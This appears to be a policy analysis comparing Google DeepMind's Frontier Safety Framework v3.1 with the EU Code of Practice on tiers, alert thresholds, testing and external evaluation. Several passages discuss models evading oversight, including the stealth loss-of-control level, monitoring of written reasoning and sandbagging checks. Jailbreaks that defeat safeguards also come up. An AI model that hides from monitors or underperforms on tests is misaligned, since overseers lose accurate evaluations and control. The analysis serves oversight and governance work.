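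A model reaches Google's stealth TCL for loss of control if Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This cautious standard puts the burden of proof on Google, but it makes the result depend on how confident the testers are. One team might rule out the danger after a few failed attempts at deception, while a more sceptical team might never rule it out. OpenAI's middle loss-of-control tier is more specific, requiring a model to evade detection reliably across several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. However, OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

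The automation CCL is the easiest of Google's levels to measure because it compares a model with real teams at roughly equal cost. However, the phrase "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" is ambiguous, since it could mean a single team or every such team. Under the first reading, a model that took over one narrow, routine job could reach the level. Google would reach it much later under the second.

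### A level that describes an outcome

The acceleration CCL fits the Code's capability condition least well. A model reaches this level when its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. Suppose Google is testing a newly trained model before release. The model could double the speed of Google's research, but nobody has used it for research yet, so on a literal reading it has not reached the level. The same model would also reach the level sooner at a company that relied on it heavily than at one that hardly used it.

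The comparison with historical rates is also a problem because Google does not say which years it counts as historical. If it compared each year with the one before, and AI had already sped up the earlier year, a steady acceleration could continue for a long time without looking substantial.

Google DeepMind gives two reasons for looking at outcomes. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, which a test of one isolated model could miss. It also assumes that no other group will put significantly more effort into ML R&D than Google does. For most risks, outsiders may get more out of a model than the company's own testers did. If Google's assumption holds, that is much less of a concern here, and Google's own experience is a good guide to what the model can do.

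These are good reasons to use Google's research progress as evidence, but Google doesn't have to define the level by that progress. It could define the level as the ability to accelerate AI development substantially and use the same evidence. METR defines its AI research tier this way. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it can make researchers work more than twice as fast. METR suggests checking this with employee surveys and controlled productivity studies, so a developer following its sample would still look at real use.

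In practice, the gap may be smaller than the wording suggests. Google sets alert thresholds for CCLs and may assess this one with capability tests as well as information about its own progress, so the tests could give a warning before research visibly sped up. But under the published definition, a model that could greatly accelerate research would not reach the CCL until it had done so.

### When a model reaches the highest level

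Google publishes only one CCL each for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. If a model reaches it, the public framework has no higher tier for that risk, although the Code requires one. For example, a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen and a later model that could design a new pathogen without human help might both be at "CBRN uplift level 1". Google would still need a safety case for each, but its framework would not have committed it to treating the more dangerous model more strictly.

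OpenAI separates such cases. Its middle CBRN tier covers models that help people with basic training make known biological or chemical threats. Its top tier covers models that help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process themselves. OpenAI also has three tiers each for cyber offence and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. The Code does not let a signatory replace tiers with monitoring for a specified risk, so Google's single exploratory CCL for manipulation is closer to compliance.

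Loss of control is more complicated. The ML R&D CCLs are higher than the stealth TCL, and Google recommends stronger security for automation than for acceleration, so it evidently ranks the three. But the TCL concerns hiding from overseers, while the CCLs concern research. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had separate misalignment CCLs. The Future of Life Institute counted two levels of instrumental reasoning among them, with automated monitoring required at the lower level and no settled approach yet for the higher. Version 3.1 replaced these CCLs with one TCL, so there is no higher stealth tier for a model that has already reached it.

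One reply Google could make is that it might have higher tiers in a version that only the AI Office sees. This is plausible because the name "level 1" suggests that Google expects a level 2. But it is unclear why Google would withhold a broad description of a higher tier, since OpenAI's published tiers show that such a description reveals little that is dangerous or commercially valuable.

Google could also add a level when it needs one. It reviews the framework at least once a year and may update its levels as a result, and Google DeepMind added the TCLs in April 2026, seven months after the previous revision. But both TCLs are below the CCLs in their domains, so version 3.1 offers no example of Google adding a tier above a CCL that its models were approaching. Measure 1.1 also requires a signatory to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If tests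 showed shortly before release that a model had reached the only cyber CCL, Google would have little time to write a new level, justify it and describe the safeguards for it. A company in that position would be tempted to set the new level well above what its model could do.

A third reply depends on the word "reached". Google could say that a CCL still counts as unreached even when Google cannot rule out that a model has reached it. According to METR, Google was one of three companies that took a precautionary approach in 2025, when it determined that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached Google's equivalent of METR's biological tier and added matching safeguards. METR notes that a company needs a second CBRN tier once it has determined that a model has reached the existing one. A finding that a model "may have" reached it does not clearly trigger that requirement.

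The argument has some force, since a company that adds safeguards early should not be worse off than one that waits for proof. But it lets a company remain officially unsure indefinitely while its models keep improving. OpenAI has instead treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. That is the better rule for deciding when to write the next tier, because extra tiers add little burden, and a company may not notice that a tier is missing until a model has passed the point where it was needed. The argument also doesn't apply to the stealth TCL, because Google defines that level by its own inability to rule out the danger.

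In METR's sample, an imaginary developer commits to always having at least one tier beyond its models' current capabilities. The August 2025 edition had one cyber tier, based on eight-hour tasks. The November edition added another for attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, with stricter access controls and stronger protection against theft. Models have improved quickly since then, so a company copying these tiers today would have to check whether its models had already passed them.

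### Alert thresholds as a safety margin

The Code requires a signatory to apply its tiers with a safety margin, because a company that tests a model only now and then, using imperfect tests, could fail to notice when the model reaches a tier. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must account for uncertainty about the sources of the risk (for example, the model might improve after its assessment), the assessment itself (for example, testers might fail to bring out the model's full abilities, which is known as under-elicitation), and the mitigations (which people or the model might get around).

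Alert thresholds allow for improvement after an assessment. Google calls the gap between an alert threshold and its CCL a "safety buffer". If progress speeds up and makes the buffer inadequate, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to Google's model card.

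The relation between test scores, the pace of progress and the time between assessments is easiest to see with numbers. **All the figures in this example are invented.** Suppose a provider has a cyber test marked out of 100 and judges that a model with a score of 80 has reached the CCL. Scores have been rising by 3 points a month, and the provider runs a full assessment every six months. A model could therefore gain 18 points between assessments, and the alert threshold should be no higher than 62:

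alert threshold = CCL score − (monthly gain × months between assessments)

A model that scores 65 in March crosses the threshold, and rightly so, because at the current pace it would reach 83 by September. A model that scores 58 would reach only 76 and does not need an alert. The right threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Invented scenario | Monthly gain | Months between assessments | Points by which tests underrate the model | Highest safe alert threshold |
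|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 3 | 6 | 0 | 62 |
| Progress doubles | 6 | 6 | 0 | 44 |
| Progress doubles, with tests twice as often | 6 | 3 | 0 | 62 |
| Starting case, but testers miss some ability | 3 | 6 | 6 | 56 |

The second and third rows correspond to the two adjustments Google allows itself, lowering the threshold and shortening the interval. Google's glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, and the example shows why this is a concern. If the provider set its threshold at 75, the 5-point gap would cover less than two months of progress. Google may well use larger gaps, but it publishes neither their size nor a fixed interval between full assessments. The steady monthly gain in the example is a simplification, since real progress tends to come in jumps when a company trains a new model.

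The last row shows the problem of under-elicitation. Suppose a model scores 58 in testing, but someone with better tools could get it to score 64. After six months of progress its real ability would be 82, above the CCL, although the alert at 62 never went off. To be safe, the provider would have to lower the alert threshold by another 6 points. Google does not describe its alert thresholds as including such an allowance. Instead, it seeks to add suitable scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and extra computing power in its evaluations, so that the score reflects what others could get from the model.

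That is a sensible way to test, but it doesn't replace a margin for tests that went badly. OpenAI makes this margin more explicit by treating one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Code also suggests looking at how accurate similar past assessments were. Google could compare its earlier test results with what outsiders later got the same models to do, and use the typical error to set its buffers. Version 3.1 does not mention such a comparison.

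Alert thresholds do little to help when mitigations fail, because they track what a model can do without its safeguards. In the invented example, suppose a released model scores 82 and its safeguards block 99 of every 100 malicious requests. Someone then discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and the safeguards now block only 60. Successful requests have risen from 1 in 100 to 40 in 100, but the model's score is still 82. An early alert does help indirectly, by giving Google more time to build and test safeguards before a model reaches a CCL.

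Google deals with failing mitigations elsewhere, in its assessment of residual risk, where it says it "could take into account" later capability improvements and the chance of people getting around the safeguards. The Code requires providers to take both into account. Replacing "could" with a binding commitment would bring Google's text much closer to Measure 4.1.

Version 3.1 sets no alert thresholds for TCLs, so it describes no buffer for a model that might reach a TCL between assessments. This matters less for CBRN, because the TCL is itself a warning that the model is moving towards the CCL. But a TCL also marks a danger in its own right, so if Google uses TCLs as tiers, the Code requires a margin for them too. The cautious wording of the stealth TCL may supply some of that margin, since a model is treated as having reached the level when there is doubt.

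### Forecasting the next tier

An alert threshold gives a few months' notice at most, and only after a model has crossed it. Measure 1.1 requires a longer-range forecast of when a signatory will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. Because the wording is "have", the forecast date may come before any public release. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Under Measure 3.5, the signatory must also use its best efforts to collect information for these estimates by monitoring models after release.

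Such a forecast would help a company judge roughly when it will need safeguards that can take a long time to build, particularly strong protection against theft. The AI Office could use the same dates to prepare its own experts. The Code recognises that information about future developments may change, so a company whose forecast turns out to be wrong has not broken a promise and risks little embarrassment.

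Version 3.1 contains no forecast, but Google probably has the data to make one. To set a useful alert threshold, it must already have some view of how fast models are improving and how far they are from a CCL. A forecast needs little more, as the invented cyber test shows. If the provider's best model scores 50, it is 30 points below the CCL and, at 3 points a month, would reach it in ten months. If the provider thinks the pace could be anywhere from 2 to 5 points a month, the forecast becomes a range of six to fifteen months, which is a format the Code accepts.

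METR's sample has a template for this duty. For each risk, the developer fills in the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a given number of months, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for doing so. The 10th percentile is the date by which the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of having such a model, so it indicates how early the safeguards might be needed. The developer then adds its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. METR leaves every figure blank, so the template shows what an answer should contain but not how difficult it is to produce a good one. METR also lists research on forecasting dangerous capabilities, including the expert forecasts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers.

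Commercial secrecy better explains the missing forecast, since competitors would learn something about Google's plans for its models from a date for the next cyber tier. OpenAI's published framework has no dates either, and OpenAI describes that document as the public summary of a Framework it maintains for the Code.

The forecast, however, depends on the tiers. If a Google model reached the only CCL for a risk, Google would have no further published tier to forecast. A forecast for the acceleration CCL would also be odd, because Google would have to predict when its own research would speed up rather than when a model would gain an ability. Clearer capability definitions and a second CCL in each misuse domain would make this duty easier to meet as well.

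### Verdicts on tiers, margins and forecasts

| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Define tiers in terms of capabilities for each specified risk | Met in the text, although the acceleration CCL describes an outcome |
| Make the tiers measurable | Not shown in public, apart from the automation CCL, which comes close |
| Include a tier the model has not reached | Met in the text while a model is below the CCL for a misuse risk; not shown in public once it reaches that CCL, or for stealth once it reaches the TCL |
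| Justify the choice of tiers | Met in the text as a general method; not shown in public for where Google placed each level |
| Safety margin for capability growth | Met in the text for CCLs; not shown in public for TCLs |
| Safety margin for under-elicitation | Not shown in public |
| Safety margin for failing mitigations | Not shown in public, since Google says only that it "could" consider them |
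| Forecast when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Not shown in public |

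## Testing the model and estimating the risk

A signatory needs test results before it can tell which tier a model has reached. Commitment 3 of the Code covers that testing and the next step, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Google's framework has fairly detailed rules on when to test. It has almost nothing on estimating probability and severity, because Google's decisions depend mainly on whether a model has reached a capability level.

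### When each document requires tests

Google and the Code both combine full assessments with lighter checks. Google DeepMind now commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, which is firmer than its stated intention in version 2.0 to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. It makes one exception, for low-risk deployments such as a trial with a few trusted testers. It may skip the assessment if its governance body would accept the remaining risk even for a model that had reached a CCL or TCL. The exception is fairly cautious, since Google has to assume that the untested model has reached one of these levels.

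In its lighter checks on later model versions, Google compares each version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks with those of the last fully assessed version. It may also run quick forms of its early warning evaluations.

Google repeats the full assessment only if a version's greater capability could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, a condition it added recently. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind treated new capabilities or a material rise in performance as enough reason to repeat it. The added condition gives Google more room to skip an assessment, but it also brings the framework close to Measure 7.6 of the Code, under which a signatory repeats its assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk.

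Besides greater capability, the Code's examples of such grounds include changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, and better testing methods. If researchers found a much better way to draw out a model's abilities, the Code would call for a new assessment even if the model had not changed. Google says it may test more often or update its safety cases after incidents, but its framework requires a new full assessment only for a more capable version.

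The European Commission's text also requires a signatory to reassess its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month. Google's framework sets no interval. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes testing "at a fixed cadence" and whenever capabilities jump, but does not specify the cadence. Google published frontier safety results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and had evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash by late August. Those dates roughly fit a six-month cycle, but Google has not committed to one.

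Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at "trigger points" between full assessments. A signatory can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or the tools it can use. The tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's full quality standards, but the signatory must describe and justify the trigger points in its Framework. Google names one trigger point, the end of a post-training run, and does not explain the choice.

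A model can also become more dangerous without further training, for example if a provider gives it web access and ten times as much computing power per answer. Google's named trigger would not apply to such a change, because no post-training run would have ended. Google has covered part of this gap in practice by running cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro both with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on each answer.

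Internal use is another weak point. Google's governance body must approve high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, for a model that has reached the stealth TCL or an ML R&D CCL. But the framework does not schedule a full assessment before the first external release, so staff could use a model in these ways before anyone knew it had reached one of these levels. The Code does not require a full assessment at that stage either, but it would let Google set a trigger point at the start of internal use, which would largely solve the problem.

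### Which models each document covers

Google's glossary defines a frontier model as a general model with "high-impact capabilities" whose agentic and reasoning abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The AI Act instead defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models from any developer.

A model must meet both parts of Google's definition, so if "high-impact capabilities" has its legal meaning, Google's class of models can be narrower than the Act's but not wider. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. That threshold does not rise when Google's best model improves, so after Google releases a much stronger model, an older or smaller Gemini model could fall outside Google's definition while the Act still covers it. Google says it may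 check models that are not on the frontier, but does not commit to doing so.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google built for speed and low cost, is a useful test of the definition. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on all eight capability benchmarks in its model card. Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased then, as The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* noted, and 3.1 Pro remained Google's reference for frontier safety. On a plain reading of the definition, 3.6 Flash was therefore a frontier model.

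Whether 3.6 Flash needed a full assessment depends on whether it was a new model or a new version of an old one. Google treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The model card traces 3.6 Flash to 3.5 Flash but does not say whether the two share a foundational training run with 3.1 Pro. Google compared 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro, found no meaningful new capabilities in the framework's risk domains, and concluded that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL. It ran additional tests only for cyber.

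That conclusion is hard to accept for AI research without more evidence. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9 percent and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6 percent. A gain of this size does not show that a model can speed up AI progress as a whole, and Google may have run tests it did not publish. But machine learning engineering is central to the ML R&D domain, and the card gives no new result for that domain.

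### The exemption for similarly safe models

The Code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", one that is no more dangerous than a model the signatory can already treat as safe. A model qualifies separately for each systemic risk. The signatory doesn't need external evaluators for any risk where the model qualifies, and it can also skip the six-monthly reassessments if the model qualifies for every risk. It must still identify the risks, run benchmarks and give the AI Office its justification for the comparison.

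The comparison begins with a safe reference model. A model can qualify if it went on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or if it has since passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. The signatory must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A pre-Code model can therefore serve as the standard of safety without having passed the Code's assessment.

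For Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro is an obvious candidate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) dates from May 2025, two months before the Code. Because Google built the model, it counts under the Code as knowing the model well enough. The main doubt concerns cyber offence, because 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold. The model could probably keep its status, since reaching the threshold does not establish that the risk is unacceptable.

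Before treating Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model from May 2026, as similarly safe to 2.5 Pro for CBRN risk, Google would have to show that it could not foresee any materially different route to harm. Google might be able to show this, although 3.5 Flash is better at carrying out long tasks on its own.

The next condition is much harder to meet. The newer model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that add no material risk. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert academic knowledge, 3.5 Flash scored 40.2 percent, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), while Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 21.6 percent. The exam does not test weapons knowledge directly, but a model that scores nearly twice as high on it would probably also do better on biology benchmarks. Google would therefore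 be unlikely to get the exemption, even if it met the final condition, which is that no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards could materially raise the risk.

A much weaker model could pass. If Google built a small translation model that scored below 2.5 Pro on every biology, hacking and AI research benchmark, and gave it equivalent safeguards, Google would have a good case for three of the four specified risks. The case would be less certain for manipulation, because a cheap, fast model could write persuasive messages in very large numbers, and the Code lists scalability as a source of risk. Releasing the model's weights would weaken the case for every risk, because users could remove the safeguards.

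Google does not appear to have claimed this exemption in public, but its Flash model cards use similar reasoning, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference. Some of these models fit the Code's test better than others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports scores that match or trail 3.1 Pro's on almost every benchmark the two share, except in knowledge work. Gemini 3.6 Flash would be hard to exempt for loss of control, because its lead over 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench is not minor. 3.1 Pro could be the reference only if the AI Office had received its Model Report, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

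### How good the tests have to be

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests in a full assessment. Results must be accurate within the test setting, be a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and be reproducible. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could, and give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody anticipated.

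Under the appendix, testers also need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power, engineering support and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an indication of the appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum.

Google states a loose aim of using suitable scaffolding and computing power, but its framework contains no other standards for elicitation, validity, open-ended testing, sandbagging, staff or time. METR's sample framework has headings for qualified teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations, so a company could easily include such standards in its own framework.

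Google's published tests are better than its framework requires. For Gemini 3 Pro, experts played through CBRN attack scenarios, and a manipulation study with 610 participants compared the model with flashcards. Google looked for sandbagging in every domain. It found transcripts in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial setting, but none in which it deliberately underperformed. Google also checked sampled transcripts for bugs that might have lowered the scores.

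The cyber results illustrate why elicitation matters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges, more than the 2.5 Pro models. Three months later, the Gemini 3 Pro report listed 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models. By then Google had raised the number of attempts 2.5 Pro got at each challenge from 50 to 100, and a single success counts as a solution. The extra attempts probably explain part of the increase, though other changes to the tests may have contributed. A determined attacker can also keep trying, so a low limit on attempts can make a model look safer than it is.

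Google's tests also have weaknesses. Some of the Gemini 3 Pro tests used an earlier version of the model, which Google judged similar enough to the final one. The AI research tests used only five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, because the other two need internet access. Google reasonably argues that a model with low scores on these narrow tasks is unlikely to speed up research as a whole, but this argument weakens as scores rise. On a scale where 1 matches a strong human-written solution, Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. Google placed all three below the alert threshold, which it has not published.

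Google has not said how many days it spent on these tests either. Its frequent releases make the 20-day figure demanding. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out in July 2026, and the model cards for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) followed in August and September. Twenty business days is about four weeks, so a separate full assessment of each model would have filled most of the time between releases. This gives Google a strong practical reason to rely on earlier results, which makes it more important that the comparisons between models are sound.

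### Whether a capability level can replace a risk estimate

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm. Google has done this in some detail. For cyber risk, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. Experts then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

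For ML R&D, Google identified four broad dangers. One is that large differences in the ability to automate research could concentrate economic power, so Google has considered at least one form of that risk.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. In its published conclusions, Google instead reports whether a model has reached a CCL or an alert threshold.

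Google could argue that this amounts to an estimate. Its misuse CCLs refer to additional expected harm at severe scale, so finding that a model is below the CCL puts a rough upper limit on the expected harm it adds. The Code accepts estimates in words, and "below the CCL" could be read as a low score. Treating the finding as an estimate is a reasonable shortcut for a model far below every level.

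It works less well near a level, because capability is only one of the things that determine risk. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, 1 percent succeed, and each success kills 200 people. If a model raises the success rate to 2 percent, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.5 to 1, which means 100 extra deaths a year:

extra deaths = (attempts with the model × success rate with it − attempts without it × success rate without it) × deaths per attack

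Suppose the model's availability also leads another 50 groups to try. The expected number of attacks rises to 2, and the extra deaths to 300. The model's test scores are the same in both cases. A capability test helps estimate the success rate, but it reveals little about how many people will try or how much damage each success would do.

Manipulation has the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest measured effect on people's beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 against a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The harm to society would depend not only on this effect on study participants, but also on how many people the model reached and what it persuaded them to do.

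Google already has some of what it needs for a proper risk estimate. For Deep Think, it asked experts how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model's help. For Gemini 3 Pro, it estimated the harm from its CBRN scenarios and used the results to decide which scenarios deserved the most attention. Google has published neither set of figures.

Google warns that the CBRN estimates are highly uncertain because historical data is so scarce. For ML R&D it does not try to quantify the harm, since the dangers are abstract and new. Precise numbers could give a false impression of knowledge, but the Code also accepts a pair of judgements such as "unlikely" and "high impact", which claims no such precision and would not help an attacker. The CCLs for ML R&D cannot supply the missing estimate, because their definitions contain no measure of harm. A model's distance from a CCL is good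 evidence for a risk estimate, but in most cases Google would still have to make the estimate.

### Alert thresholds that Gemini models have crossed

Before Gemini 4, Google reported alerts in only two domains, cyber and CBRN. The table covers Google's reports and model cards from 2025 to August 2026.

| Model | Alert threshold reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyber | Mitigations and more frequent testing |
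| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cyber and CBRN | Extra CBRN safeguards and a safety case before launch |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | Harder cyber tests; CCL not reached; mitigations continued |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cyber | Additional cyber tests; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | Not stated | Additional cyber tests because of earlier alerts; CCL not reached |
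| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Not stated | Additional cyber tests; stronger CBRN and cyber safeguards; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Not stated | No CCL or TCL reached |

Deep Think is the best example of the system working as intended. Eight internal and seven external experts tested it on CBRN scenarios and judged that it gave substantial help with some stages of an attack. Because it was unclear whether the model had reached the CCL, Google added monitoring, account enforcement and measures to block dangerous answers, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before launch. Google later concluded from further analysis that the model had been below the CCL, but the precautions still made sense because it could not have known that at the time.

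The cyber alert also led to better tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so the old test could measure little further progress. Google had already prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and the model completed none of them. Google also kept running extra cyber tests on later models. It reported no such tests for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but this is less worrying because that model generally scores lower than 3.1 Pro.

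The CBRN results are harder to interpret because Google changed its framework between the two models. Deep Think crossed the CBRN alert threshold under version 2.0, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross it under version 3.0. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a difficult virology test. The new framework therefore probably explains much of the difference in results. Google says version 3.0 reflects real-world harm more accurately, and the company kept its CBRN mitigations in place.

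Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness, AI self-regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* makes a similar criticism about cyber, arguing that Gemini 3 Pro may have reached the CCL as defined in version 2.0, which required a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The new definition refers to expected harm instead. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 realistic challenges, which counts against the claim, but Google published no estimate of the cost reduction, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Google could have avoided much of this doubt by reporting results for the first model after the change under both definitions.

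A smaller problem of the same kind arose when Google introduced TCLs in April 2026. The cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash came out afterwards but mention only CCLs, and both rely on a February assessment of 3.1 Pro that predates TCLs. In an August card for its audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) said that neither 3.1 Pro nor 3.7 Flash had reached a TCL. Google had therefore applied TCLs to 3.1 Pro by August, but the cards do not show whether it had done so before releasing 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

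### Verdicts on testing and risk estimation

| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Full assessment before placing a new model on the market | Met in the text for models that fit Google's definition; not shown in public for others the Act may cover |
| Repeat the assessment when its justification no longer holds | Met in the text for greater capabilities; not shown in public for other grounds |
| Reassess the most capable models every six months | Not shown in public, although Google's published tests roughly fit that interval |
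| Lighter tests at trigger points | Met in the text for the end of post-training; met in practice only for extra computing power per answer |
| Justify the trigger points | Not shown in public |
| Strong elicitation and checks for sandbagging | Met in practice only |
| Valid and reproducible tests | Met in practice only for some checks on validity; not shown in public for reproducibility |
| Open-ended testing | Met in practice only |
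| Qualified testers with enough time | Not shown in public |
| Model the risk | Met in the text for Google's four domains |
| Estimate probability and severity | Met in practice only for parts of CBRN, without published figures; not shown in public for the other risks |

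## Bringing in independent external evaluators

Google designed, ran and scored most of the tests described so far. The Code does not let a provider rely on its own results alone, and it creates two duties to involve outsiders. Appendix 3.5 covers tests by external evaluators during the full assessment, before a model goes on the market, and Measure 3.5 covers access for outside researchers once the model is available.

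### Outside tests before release

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's text requires qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the provider's own teams, to test the model for each systemic risk. Their tests must meet the same quality standards as internal ones, so a few brief, informal conversations with the model would not be enough. The appendix sets no minimum number of evaluators. One organisation could cover both cyber offence and loss of control if it had expertise in both.

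Evaluators qualify if they know the risk area, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The provider must give them the same resources as its own testers, including past test results and an indicative 20 business days for testing. Where appropriate, they also get the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards.

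Access to that version matters because safeguards can hide a model's capabilities. If a model refuses all of a tester's 100 questions about a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusals work, but not what an attacker could get by defeating them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues) argues for testing models both with and without safeguards, and for giving government agencies access to the unprotected version. It found that most companies reported only one kind of result.

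The provider needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their inputs and outputs. Without this rule, secret test questions could end up in the next model's training data, and that model would then score well without being any safer.

The Code calls an evaluator independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider or its subsidiaries and associates, and is free from the provider's control in reaching its conclusions. A contract that let Google rewrite the conclusions would fail this test whatever the fee. The Code does not forbid payment or specify how much income makes an evaluator dependent. A consultancy could afford to lose a Google contract over an unwelcome finding if the contract brought in 2 percent of its revenue, but probably not if it brought in 70 percent.

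A provider must use outside evaluators unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question, or the provider cannot appoint anyone qualified. To rely on the second exception, the provider must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

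The second exception is hard to use at the last minute. A call open for 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting time for contracts and security checks. A provider planning a mid-October release would have to open its call by mid-August. At the pace of its Flash releases in the summer of 2026, Google would need standing arrangements with evaluators rather than a new search for each model.

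### Access after release

People find new uses and new jailbreaks after a model comes out, and the provider's own staff will not notice all of them. Measure 3.5 therefore requires the provider to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access can be through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or on the provider's premises or hardware. Only the exception for similarly safe models applies, so a provider can't escape this duty by showing that it searched for evaluators and found none.

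The provider must publish criteria for assessing applications, so evaluators can apply without an invitation. The criteria can be stricter for the model version without safeguards than for the public one. This seems sensible, since a leaked login to the version without safeguards could do far more damage.

The measure also bars the provider from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators over their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not misusing user data and not using findings as threats. Evaluators must also follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

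The ban on technical retaliation would probably cover a provider that cuts off an evaluator's access because of a critical paper, but it might not cover one that leaves that evaluator off the list for the next model. The ban appears in the measure on access after release, and Appendix 3.5 does not repeat it for evaluators who test before release. The rules on independence give those evaluators some protection, as does Measure 7.4, which lets them keep control over publishing their findings when the provider attaches their reports to its Model Report.

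### What Google's framework promises

Version 3.1 mentions external parties several times but does not commit Google DeepMind to having them test a model. Google DeepMind says it will involve "internal and external experts as needed" when analysing how close a model is to a capability level. It lists external evaluations among the evidence it reviews "as appropriate". Its summary of what a frontier safety framework should contain includes involving external parties "where required or appropriate" to help guide the approach.

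*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, objects that none of this tells readers when or how Google would bring in outside experts, what role they would have, or what information they would get. It points to Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Reviewing a report is different from testing a model, but Anthropic's commitment shows that a company can state in advance when it will ask for outside scrutiny.

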